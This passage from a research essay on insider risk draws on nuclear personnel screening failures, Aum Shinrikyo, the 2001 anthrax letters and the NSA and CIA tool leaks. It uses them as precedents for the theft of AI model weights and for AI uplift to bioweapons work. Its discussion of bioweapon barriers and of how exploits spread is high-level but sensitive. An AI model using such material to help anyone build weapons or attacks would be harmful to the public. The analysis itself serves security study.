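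Nuclear weapons played no part in these deaths, and in a group of more than 70,000 people even very good screening would not prevent every violent crime. It is more worrying that colleagues had seen warning signs beforehand and none of them reached the officials responsible for the programme. The Marine had talked about suicide, but the others thought he was joking. The second technician drank heavily, carried an unauthorised handgun and said he would have no problem killing anyone.

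A review by the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, suggested that this was not unusual. In *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), a senior Pentagon official acknowledged that reports from colleagues were "rarely a factor" in alerting supervisors, and the rules did not then require such reports. The auditors also found that the Navy did not require periodic reinvestigations. At one site, 6 of the 54 personnel files they read showed that the person had used drugs before joining the service, and the files did not explain why officials had accepted this. The auditors visited only four sites, so their findings may not represent the whole programme.

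The Pentagon was already rewriting its rules to require people to report their colleagues. Events at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana later showed that a written duty to report can achieve little. Officers there operate long-range nuclear missiles, and at the time they took three tests a month on their work. From November 2011 to November 2013, some of them shared answers by text message. Investigators implicated 100 of the base's about 200 missile officers and later cleared nine, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014). Some had cheated many times, some once, and some had only known about the cheating. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said things could have gone very differently if just one person had spoken up.

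Investigators found the answers on officers' phones while looking into illegal drugs. Three of the four officers at the centre of the cheating were also suspects in the drug case. Newstalk KGVO reported that the official inquiry concluded the cheating might otherwise have stayed hidden. So two years of continuous evaluation, with a duty to report and frequent contact between officers and commanders, had not revealed misconduct involving nearly half of the crews.

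General Stephen Wilson, who led the command responsible for the missiles, defended the force by pointing out that 99.5 per cent of its 25,000 people did their jobs well. But most of those people were not missile officers, so this was the wrong comparison. He was more convincing when he said that the officers did not need to cheat to pass. The pass mark was 90 per cent, but commanders used the scores to decide promotions, and officers felt they had to get everything right. The cheating is therefore better evidence that the crews would break rules together and keep quiet about it than that they were incompetent.

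That is a problem for the two-person rule, which depends on the second person objecting. If 91 of 200 officers took part in the cheating or knew about it, and the base had paired them at random, both members of about one pair in five would have been involved. Sharing test answers is much less serious than helping to steal or launch a weapon, and most of these officers would surely have refused to do that, but many officers at Malmstrom did not object to the smaller breach.

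Wilson said there was no evidence of cheating at the other missile bases. He had asked every crew member, and none admitted to knowing of any. Investigators did not search phones at those bases, because no evidence led them there. Officers at Malmstrom had stayed silent about cheating for two years, so the crews' answers are weak evidence that there was none elsewhere.

The Air Force removed nine leaders at Malmstrom, and the base's senior officer resigned. The Air Force also stopped recording test scores beyond pass or fail, to reduce the pressure for perfect results. A separate review made more than 300 recommendations on morale, working conditions and culture, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015). Wilson also said that people did not admit weaknesses because they feared that any error might end their careers. The reliability programme has the same problem. GAO described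 removal as a safety measure, not a punishment, but someone who loses a nuclear job may see it as one, and so may a friend who is deciding whether to report him.

### The drug ring at F.E. Warren

A wing at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming operates a third of the 400 American Minuteman missiles. In March 2016 investigators there discovered a group of airmen who had been buying, selling and taking LSD for months. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that the Air Force disciplined 14 airmen and that courts martial convicted six of them of using or distributing the drug. One deserted to Mexico. Prosecutors did not accuse anyone of taking drugs on duty, but one airman admitted that he could not have responded to a nuclear security emergency while on LSD, according to the Southeast Missourian.

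LSD can cause flashbacks, so a single use should have disqualified anyone in the reliability programme. But KCUR (2018) reported that the Pentagon had stopped testing for it. Investigators found the group only because one of its members posted drug-related material on social media.

In July 2025, an airman in the unit that guards the same base was fatally shot when a colleague pointed a pistol at him, apparently as a joke. Two other airmen in the unit who saw it happen later pleaded guilty to making false statements to investigators, Task & Purpose reported. The armed services may write separate reliability rules for guards, so neither case is purely a test of the Personnel Reliability Program. But both show how readily young people who live and work together will protect one another from their superiors.

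Investigators discovered the misconduct at Malmstrom and F.E. Warren by luck, so an unknown number of similar cases may have gone undetected. The programme may also be weakest in war, when it matters most. Abrams noted that the Pentagon described it as a peacetime programme whose procedures might be impractical in war, when unscreened people might end up handling weapons.

### What the absence of a theft can prove

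No theft of an American nuclear weapon is publicly known. This is good evidence that the protections together have worked against the attempts people have actually made, but much weaker evidence of how well screening works on its own.

Screening has never been the only obstacle to theft. The weapons are heavy, and they sit in missile silos, submarines and storage sites behind fences, alarms and armed guards. A thief who got one out would still have to get past the coded lock, if the weapon had one, and eventually replace parts. These obstacles would also discourage people from trying. If hardly anyone has made a serious attempt, the record would look the same whether screening was excellent or useless. Measuring the effect of screening would require comparing sites with the same guards and locks but different screening, and no government is likely to run that experiment.

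Sixty years without a theft is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose the chance of a theft is the same every year, *p*, and the public would hear about any theft. The chance of sixty years without one is then (1 − *p*)<sup>60</sup>, which is about 16 per cent if the yearly risk is 3 per cent. A risk that high would be intolerable for a nuclear weapon, yet the record alone is not enough to rule it out confidently.

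The Malmstrom case offers a small comparison between protecting warheads and protecting information. The officers there had been through the programme's checks, and nobody has suggested that any of them took a warhead. But one of the text messages contained a photograph of a classified test answer, and eight officers came under investigation for mishandling classified information. They probably meant no harm to the country. Still, the screening did not stop officers from copying secrets with a phone, which they could do without moving anything heavy or breaking a lock.

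## The 2001 anthrax letters and Aum Shinrikyo: skill inside and outside a laboratory

An officer at Malmstrom could copy a classified answer with a phone, but making a biological weapon takes laboratory skill as well as instructions, and people learn that skill mostly by doing the work. In the early 1990s Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult with little of that skill, spent large sums on biological weapons and apparently harmed nobody with them. In 2001 someone sent anthrax through the American post and killed five people, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army laboratory. According to Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, these are the only two known attempts outside government programmes to make and spread an airborne biological weapon, so any lesson from them rests on very little evidence.

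### What Aum Shinrikyo did

Aum Shinrikyo began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and about two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse and later decided that the cult should hasten it by attacking people. The change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

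Aum was willing to spend millions more on weapons, and it built its own production sites. The head of its biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had pursued doctoral studies in virology. Another senior member was a medical doctor. Aum had far more money and people than the criminal group that RAND imagined trying to steal model weights.

Between 1990 and 1993 the cult repeatedly tried to spread two biological agents, one of them anthrax, in and around Tokyo. Nobody among the public seems to have fallen ill, and neither did the cult members who accidentally exposed themselves. The police did not notice the first attacks. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings, and the police took samples but did not test them until after the cult attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995.

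In that attack on 20 March 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin on underground trains. The sarin killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Bleek notes that the cult killed and injured people with sarin on several occasions. It also murdered a member who wanted to leave, and a lawyer together with his wife and one-year-old son. So Aum was very dangerous. Only its biological programme failed outright, although its chemical attacks also fell far short of starting an apocalypse.

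### Why the biological programme failed

Most of what outsiders know about the programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a team that interviewed important members of the cult, including some on death row. Apparently nobody had questioned them in detail about biology before, because the Japanese authorities cared more about the chemical weapons that had killed people. The members were recalling events from many years earlier and had reasons to present themselves well, and parts of the story are still unclear. Bleek, whose account of the study is the main source here, worked on its early stages.

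One cause was that the cult's scientists had the wrong experience. The head of the programme had studied viruses, but the cult was trying to work with bacteria, and Bleek concludes that he lacked the tacit knowledge for that. Laboratory work involves many judgements like knowing when dough has been kneaded enough. A cookery book can say to stop when it feels right, but only someone who has made bread knows how that feels. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig said at the launch of his study that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a trained person making a chemical weapon can follow a recipe. This would explain why the cult managed to kill with chemistry but not with biology.

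Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist who interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists, thinks the problem is general. In her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* she explains that living organisms react to their surroundings and to how people handle them, so they behave unpredictably, and biological weapons demand more specialised knowledge than other weapons. She found that programmes rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, however much they spent. In an earlier article with the same title (Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012), she argued that even a programme with the necessary information and experts can fail, because much depends on how the scientists share what they know and learn from one another.

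Ouagrham-Gormley found that secrecy particularly handicaps covert programmes because their members cannot share knowledge freely, and she names Aum as one of the groups in which these obstacles had the same effect as in state programmes. The cult avoided legitimate suppliers because it feared the police would trace its purchases. Its members could also hardly discuss a failing experiment with anyone outside the cult, as a university scientist could with a colleague.

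Fear of discovery also delayed the cult's biological weapons programme by more than a year. In autumn 1990 the police arrested three of the cult's leaders for fraud in a land purchase. The police did not know that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land, but its leaders took the arrests as a sign of a coming raid and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities. They did not return to biological weapons in earnest until 1992.

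The cult also divided the work badly. About a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle carried out the attacks and other serious crimes, while ordinary members staffed the production sites, probably often without knowing what the sites were for. This helped keep the work secret, but workers who do not know what they are making are unlikely to notice when it goes wrong. The inner circle also had many other projects to distract it. They bought a military helicopter, planned to prospect for uranium in Australia, and sent people to Serbia to read about machines that were supposed to cause earthquakes.

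Haste may have been the cult's most damaging fault. It twice began large-scale production without evidence that it had obtained anything harmful, and Bleek thinks it most likely failed because it never had obtained anything harmful. When an early test showed no effect, the cult used the material anyway. A patient team would have investigated first, but Asahara gave the orders, and he seems to have restarted the programme in 1992 on a whim.

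Because so many things went wrong, we can't tell how much each contributed. Bleek thinks that if the cult had overcome one obstacle, it would probably soon have met another. He also thinks its failure owed as much to bungling as to the difficulty of biological weapons, so a more competent group might do better. Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence suggests otherwise, because well-run state programmes had money, legal protection and excellent scientists, and their progress was still slow and disappointing. Both views could be right if competence shortens the work but doesn't make it easy.

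Aum kept trying to kill people through years of failure with biological weapons, and relied increasingly on chemical weapons, which it could make. The difficulty of biology gave the authorities roughly five years between the first biological attack and the subway attack, but they used little of that time because they did not know what the cult was doing. The police even had samples from the cult's own neighbourhood but did not test them.

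### The scientist at Fort Detrick

The anthrax letters went to news organisations and members of Congress in September and October 2001. They infected 22 people, five of whom died, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center. The Justice Department named Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's medical research institute for infectious diseases at Fort Detrick, Maryland, as the sender.

Ivins died by suicide in 2008, so no jury heard the case. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not definitively establish where the anthrax in the letters came from. The committee did not judge whether Ivins was guilty, and the investigators had also relied on other evidence. The scientific part of the case was therefore weaker than the Justice Department's confidence suggested.

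If the investigators were right that Ivins sent the letters, he had nearly everything that Aum lacked. He had worked at the institute since 1980 and had two decades of experience, a well-equipped laboratory, expert colleagues and authorised access to anthrax. Aum had to hide its buildings, purchases and staff, whereas Ivins had an official reason to be in the laboratory and had to hide only what he intended to do.

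The letters killed fewer people than the subway attack, but this is a poor guide to what an insider could do, because the attackers had different aims. The panel that later studied Ivins thought he wanted revenge, and redemption after people had questioned his work on the anthrax vaccine, according to Good Morning America's *2001 Anthrax Attacks Were Preventable*. Asahara wanted to bring about the end of the world, but his organisation of thousands, which wanted to kill as many people as it could, did less harm with biological weapons than one skilled man with a limited aim.

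### What the background checks missed

In 2009 a federal judge authorised a review of Ivins's mental health records and of the lessons to be drawn from them. The nine-member Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel, which included psychiatrists, a toxicologist and two American Red Cross officials, published its findings in March 2011. It found that Ivins already had a long history of mental illness when he joined the institute. The panel's chairman, Gregory Saathoff, told reporters that this history would have disqualified Ivins from a Secret-level clearance if officials had known about it (ABC News, 2011).

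Officials could have learned that Ivins was dangerous. About a year before he joined, he had revealed a dangerous side of himself to a psychiatrist, whom he later named on his disclosure forms. According to CBS News, the panel found that background investigators never interviewed her or read her records. Ivins left out other important information, and the investigators did not follow up on contradictions in what he told them. The panel concluded that his history should have kept him from getting a clearance or working with dangerous pathogens. Lawfare reported that the panel also found that only his involuntary commitment for psychiatric treatment had prevented a mass shooting.

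An Army spokeswoman said that Ivins received his clearance in September 2004, although people often describe him as a cleared scientist at the time of the letters. He had authorised access to anthrax in 2001, so he was an insider whatever his formal status. The later date makes the Army's checks look worse, because the Army would have approved him three years after the attacks, while the FBI was looking for the sender. The Army withdrew his access to the type of anthrax used in the letters only in November 2007, after the FBI had raided his house. He lost access to all the laboratories the following March, after he failed to report an accident immediately.

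The same spokeswoman told CBS News that the Army did not require periodic reinvestigations until 2009. The new requirement brought Fort Detrick closer to the continuous evaluation of personnel in the nuclear forces. But the most important warning about Ivins dated from before he was hired, so one thorough initial check might have been enough. Repeating the check every few years would not have helped if each new investigator had also failed to call the psychiatrist.

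The panel's findings need some caution because Saathoff had advised the FBI during the investigation, and the panel was studying a man the government had already named as a murderer. Many people with a history of mental illness never hurt anyone. An employer that excluded all of them would lose good scientists and lead others to hide their treatment. The panel's criticism of the screening procedure is more convincing than its diagnosis, since the criticism does not depend on hindsight. Ivins gave the investigators a name and they did not use it, which would be a failure of screening even if somebody else had sent the letters.

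### When both barriers fail together

Operational difficulty does almost nothing to stop a member of laboratory staff who has passed screening, because laboratories hire people who have the skill to do the work. Treating the two barriers as independent therefore understates the risk from insiders. Suppose, for illustration, that screening misses one in a hundred people who intend harm, and that one person in a hundred has the skill to do it. If the two were independent, only one malicious person in 10,000 would get past both. But nearly everyone whom a laboratory's screening misses has the skill, so the figure for its malicious applicants is much closer to one in a hundred.

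We can therefore learn little from Aum's problems about the danger from insiders. An insider's employer can still check its inventory, watch its laboratories and require a second person to be present, but it can't count on the work being too difficult for the insider. An engineer at an AI company who already knows how to run the model is in much the same position as Ivins was.

Outsiders are less dangerous mainly because few people who want to kill also have the expertise and resources to do it. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* makes this point about biological attacks and reports the fear of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could give intelligence to people who are malicious but otherwise average. If AI can do that, operational difficulty will protect less against outsiders too. A thief could also ask a stolen model how to do the next part of the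 work, which isn't possible with a stolen aircraft.

### Does AI supply the missing skill?

In January 2024, Ouagrham-Gormley argued in a podcast from George Mason University (2024) that AI does not remove the barrier, because new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve. She was talking about models much weaker than today's. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored higher than 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post on the website of METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. It was still unclear whether a beginner could turn such answers into practical work, so the post's writer had helped to run a laboratory trial.

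*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes that trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory, but their only instruction was safety training and, before the start, four hours of training in how to use AI. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks.

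Very few did in either group. The table compares the result with what the researchers assumed when they planned the trial and what a separate group of specialists and experienced forecasters predicted.

| Share completing the core sequence | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecasters' prediction | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

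Too few people finished for the trial to have much chance of detecting a moderate effect, so it does not show that AI made no difference. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. That is compatible with anything from AI cutting the rate by about three quarters to AI raising it more than two and a half times. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, they would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

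There were signs of a modest benefit from AI. At keeping cells alive, 68.8 per cent of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the tasks. When they pooled all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range again included no benefit.

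The participants' ratings suggest that missing tacit knowledge was part of the problem. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how a careful movement or a healthy cell looks. But the models also gave bad advice, so missing tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, said they often produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, later analysed the participants' conversations and found frequent errors, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

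How much newer models will help beginners depends on why the beginners in the trial failed. If they lacked hands-on practice, a more accurate chatbot would help only a little. If the chatbot misled them, better models will weaken the barrier even if users learn nothing more. Both causes probably contributed, but the trial cannot show how much each did.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory, hide from the police or combine the separate tasks into one project. But they could work only four hours a day and could not study at home or ask another person for help. The researchers also arranged for the models to run without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so in that respect the AI group was more like someone with stolen weights than an ordinary customer. Even so, Hong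 and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

### What has changed since the trial

The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026. Evidence on newer systems comes mostly from written and computer-based tests, where AI helps much more. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, cite a study of eight sets of computer-based tasks in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than beginners with only the internet. Studies by OpenAI and RAND with older models found no significant improvement in how well people planned an attack.

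People do not get the full benefit of a model, though. On a difficult virology test, leading experts averaged 22 per cent on questions in their field, beginners with AI scored 28 per cent, and the latest models alone scored between 55 and 61 per cent. The beginners would have scored higher by copying the model's answers, but presumably they did not know when to trust it or what to ask.

Chan and colleagues conclude that tacit knowledge is still a substantial barrier in the laboratory, but they also report that one group of researchers thinks others have exaggerated it. That group found that current models could accurately guide a user through producing a known virus. This finding is evidence about the quality of the instructions, not about whether a beginner could carry them out. Hong and colleagues tested what beginners could do, but nobody has repeated the test with instructions this good.

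Machines may eventually do more of the laboratory handling. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which a laboratory robot assembled DNA by following programs that an OpenAI model had written. A beginner with such a robot would need less manual practice, but would need the robot, its supplies and someone to repair it. Part of the barrier would move from skill to equipment, and the companies that sell or rent out the equipment could check who their customers are.

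Greater skill would not lead to a proportional increase in attacks, either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would expect the chance of a human-caused outbreak to be twice as high if a future trial found that AI made beginners five times as successful. This is a judgement and not a measurement, but the forecasters evidently think that attackers face obstacles besides a lack of skill.

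### Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5, its most capable model at the time. It released the model to the public with extra safeguards under the name Claude Fable 5, and planned to give vetted users access to the biological abilities of Mythos 5. A model crosses the lower of the assessment's two thresholds if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic could not say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 had crossed this threshold, so it applied the protections it would use if the model had.

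The higher threshold concerns new kinds of weapons, which are now hard to develop mainly because few specialists have the expertise. A model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of those specialists. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It thought the model could probably speed up the work of expert teams and materially improve their chances of success.

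The strongest evidence came from an exercise in protecting crops from disease. Teams of one biologist and one AI expert had 16 hours to design a strategy. Three of the teams had a specialist in plant diseases and three had a biologist from another field. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. In a separate trial, five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and outside testing found critical gaps in every plan. Reviewers found that the model recovered badly from its own mistakes and that its assessments of its first ideas were too optimistic.

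These tests were small and involved no laboratory work, and Anthropic was judging its own product. They measured whether a team could write a good plan, so they do not contradict the trial by Hong and colleagues, which measured whether a beginner could carry one out. In Anthropic's chemistry tests, the model helped non-experts, but it helped people with more expertise more. If the same is true in biology, AI will reduce the outsider's disadvantage but give more help to a trained insider, or to a group that has recruited one.

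Anthropic also considered what would happen if someone obtained the model without its safeguards. It thought a determined, highly capable state could have a significant chance of doing so, for example by stealing the weights, but did not believe such states were prioritizing this. Chan and colleagues expect AI to improve a state's abilities by a smaller proportion, because a state already has specialists and laboratories, but note that even a small improvement could matter more for a state. A lone thief with the same weights could get advice at any time, but would still have to do the laboratory work that most of the beginners in the trial failed to complete.

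## Hacking tools taken from the NSA and the CIA

A hacking tool is a computer file, as model weights are. A thief can copy it while the owner keeps the original, and misusing it does not require a laboratory. The closest precedents for a theft of weights are therefore the thefts of hacking tools from two American intelligence agencies, both of which screen their staff very strictly. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools that the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers intelligence from electronic communications, had used to break into computers. In 2016 a software developer at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) copied his unit's tools and sent them to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents.

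### EternalBlue and the Shadow Brokers

An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. It is most valuable while the software's maker does not know about the flaw, because the maker cannot yet issue a patch (an update that removes the flaw). EternalBlue, an NSA exploit, worked on some versions of Microsoft Windows. The NSA used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw.

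Former NSA employees anonymously described the agency's use of EternalBlue to The Washington Post, in an article the Daily Herald reprinted as *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*. One said using it was "like fishing with dynamite". In the early years it often crashed the computers it was meant to enter, so staff needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target. Some officials discussed whether the flaw it exploited was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. The approval rules restricted only NSA staff, so anyone else with a copy of the tool could ignore them, just as someone with stolen weights could ignore an AI company's rules for its customers.

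The Shadow Brokers released a first set of tools in August 2016 and offered the rest to the highest bidder, but apparently found no buyer. American officials decided that the tools had lost much of their intelligence value and that the NSA should warn the companies whose products were affected. The NSA warned Microsoft, which issued a patch on 14 March 2017. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published a much larger collection that included EternalBlue.

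The Daily Herald explains that this release was so dangerous because the group published finished exploits, which "even a novice hacker" could use to cause damage. If the group had published only a description of the flaw, other hackers would have needed time and talent to turn it into a tool.

### WannaCry

Four weeks later, on 12 May, the ransomware WannaCry began to spread. Ransomware locks the files on a computer so that attackers can demand payment to unlock them. WannaCry's makers had combined EternalBlue with code that spread the ransomware from one computer to the next without human help. This took some skill, but they did not have to find the flaw or write the exploit themselves.

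The National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, reported in its *Investigation* (2017) that WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England, the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts, which run hospitals and other services. It locked devices at 34 of them. The other 46 reported disruption without an infection, in some cases because they had shut down their email as a precaution. WannaCry also infected 595 general practices. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the true total was over 19,000. Five hospital trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere.

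That evening, a security researcher activated a "kill switch" that stopped WannaCry from locking more devices. Without it, the disruption could have been much worse. The NHS had a response plan but had never rehearsed it locally, so at first nobody was sure who was in charge.

### NotPetya

On 27 June a second attack, NotPetya, spread from Ukraine. The attackers had hidden it in accounting software that Ukrainian businesses used for their taxes, and it reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian branches. It looked like ransomware, but the attackers kept no record of the codes that would have unlocked the files. The White House blamed the Russian military and called NotPetya "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history".

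*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, calculates part of the cost of NotPetya. It lists eight large listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that NotPetya hit directly, which together lost about $1.8 billion. Merck, a drug company, reported the largest loss, $670 million, followed by FedEx with $400 million and the shipping company Maersk with $300 million. Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days.

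Their customers lost a conservatively estimated $7.3 billion, four times the direct losses. The economists calculated this by comparing the customers' profits with those of similar firms. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most. The real total was probably higher, because the study left out Ukrainian firms, government agencies and hospitals. The security company ESET located 80 per cent of the damage in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018).

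EternalBlue was only partly responsible for these losses. NotPetya combined it with another tool that hackers already had, which let the malware spread from unpatched computers to patched ones on the same network. Russian military hackers could presumably have attacked Ukraine without the NSA's exploit, but the exploit helped the attack spread as fast and as far as it did.

### How the NSA lost the tools

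Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the tools. In 2016 the FBI arrested Harold Martin, a former NSA contractor who had taken home a huge number of secret files over many years. Former officials said his files included the same tools. He later pleaded guilty to keeping secret information and was sentenced to nine years in prison. The authorities have not shown that he gave anything to the Shadow Brokers, and the group kept posting messages while he was in custody. Some observers suspect Russia, but there is no public proof of that either.

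Another group had some of the tools before the Shadow Brokers published them. *Buckeye*, by the security company Symantec, traced a variant of DoublePulsar, one of the tools in the April release, to an attack in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016, more than a year before that release. Symantec calls the attackers Buckeye, and Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) reports their link to China. Buckeye's version differed from the published one, so it probably came from a different source.

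Symantec thinks Buckeye may have rebuilt the tool from traces it recorded during an NSA attack, and considers a badly protected server or a disloyal insider less likely. If Buckeye did rebuild it this way, the NSA gave its opponents the tool by using it, and screening staff or securing servers would not have helped. Model weights are safer in this respect, because a company that runs a model for customers sends them answers and keeps the weights on its own machines.

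Buckeye used its copy for spying and did not publish it. Symantec publicly reported this use in 2019, three years after the first known attack, though the NSA may have known sooner. The Shadow Brokers, by contrast, revealed that they had the tools when they began releasing them in August 2016.

### Joshua Schulte and Vault 7

The CIA case is much clearer because prosecutors had to prove it in court. Joshua Schulte worked from 2012 to 2016 as a software developer with a security clearance in the Center for Cyber Intelligence, the CIA unit that breaks into foreign computers. For a time he also helped administer a server that held the unit's development work.

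*Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) describes the theft. In March 2016, managers moved Schulte to another branch after disputes with a fellow developer. In April, he used his administrator's powers to regain control of a project they had removed him from. They noticed, warned him and ordered that developers lose those powers, but he had secretly kept a way into the server. On the evening of 20 April, after his colleagues had left, he copied the unit's archives from the backups and deleted hundreds of log files that could have exposed him. He then sent the material to WikiLeaks from home.

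At Malmstrom, where missile officers cheated on tests, colleagues knew about misconduct and said nothing. Schulte's managers, by contrast, acted on a warning sign, as a screening programme is supposed to make them do, but they failed to make sure that his access had ended. Prosecutors said he wanted revenge for the way the CIA had treated his security breaches. If they were right, the discipline that should have reduced the danger also gave him a motive while he could still reach the files.

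WikiLeaks began publishing the collection, which it called Vault 7, on 7 March 2017. The collection revealed how the CIA broke into smartphones and tried to turn internet-connected televisions into listening devices, according to Fortune (2024). The CIA had not known that anything was missing during the ten and a half months before publication.

A jury convicted Schulte of the theft in July 2022, more than six years after it happened. In February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, mostly for the leak but also for images and videos of child sexual abuse that investigators found on his computer. *A record sentence in the ‘Vault 7’ leak case*, from the American press-freedom organisation RCFP, called it the longest sentence yet for disclosing defence secrets outside traditional spying for a state. The disclosures cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars. Such a sentence may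 deter some future thieves, but it could not undo the leak. It was also possible for Schulte to leak from jail, where he used smuggled phones to send more secrets to a reporter.

### The CIA's review of its own security

The CIA's internal report on the loss, *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), described everyday security in the unit as "woefully lax". Users shared administrators' passwords, there were no effective controls on portable storage, and old files stayed available indefinitely. Most of the sensitive tools were kept together on the network, so someone who needed one could reach many others.

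The network also lacked monitoring of user activity, so the task force could only estimate that Schulte had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The task force admitted that if he had given the files to a hostile state and nobody had published them, the CIA might still not have known about the theft. This supports the earlier suspicion that the record of model weight thefts is incomplete.

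Even so, the network met every CIA requirement then in force. Senator Ron Wyden's office pointed out in *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report* that Congress had exempted intelligence agencies from the security rules for the rest of the government because it assumed they would do better on their own. Wyden, who obtained the review after prosecutors used it as evidence, called the exemption a mistake.

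The task force also found weaknesses in personnel screening. The medical, personnel and security offices and line managers each knew things about staff but did not always combine that information. Administrators of the CIA's main network got extra security reviews, but administrators of separate systems like Schulte's did not, even though they could copy the most dangerous files.

The task force thought, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the archive folder that held the final versions of all the tools. WikiLeaks had published older versions when newer ones would have been easier to use, which suggests that it lacked the newer ones. The folder was also better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to move. This is weak evidence that large files are safer, because size was only one of the reasons and prosecutors later said that Schulte had taken the entire archives.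 It is still relevant to model weights, because a large model's files are also big.

No outbreak like WannaCry followed Vault 7, possibly because WikiLeaks had published mainly manuals and a limited amount of source code by October 2017, whereas the Shadow Brokers had published tools that were ready to run. RAND draws a similar distinction between stolen training methods and stolen weights, which are ready to use.

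### How the tools differ from aircraft and warheads

After WannaCry, Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017) compared the loss of the NSA's exploits to a theft of Tomahawk missiles. In some ways the comparison is too mild, because exploits, unlike missiles, can be stolen without the owner noticing and used more than once. The table compares the software with the aircraft and nuclear weapons in the earlier cases.

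| Stage | Aircraft and nuclear weapons | NSA and CIA tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining access | Guards and screening; for American warheads, never one person alone | Screening, but one CIA developer could reach the archives alone |
| Taking the thing | The owner can count what is missing | The owner still has everything and may notice nothing |
| Making it work | Trained crews, and codes for many warheads | Much less skill than the authors needed |
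| Keeping it working | Spare parts and maintenance | No upkeep, but patches reduce the number of targets |
| Causing harm | Limited by the number of aircraft or warheads | More than 200,000 computers in a single outbreak |

Access is the easiest of these differences to change. If the CIA had required two people for any access to its backups, as the armed forces do for warheads, Schulte would have had to deceive or recruit a colleague. Copying a file takes no heavy equipment, so one person can do it alone unless the owner sets up controls to prevent it.

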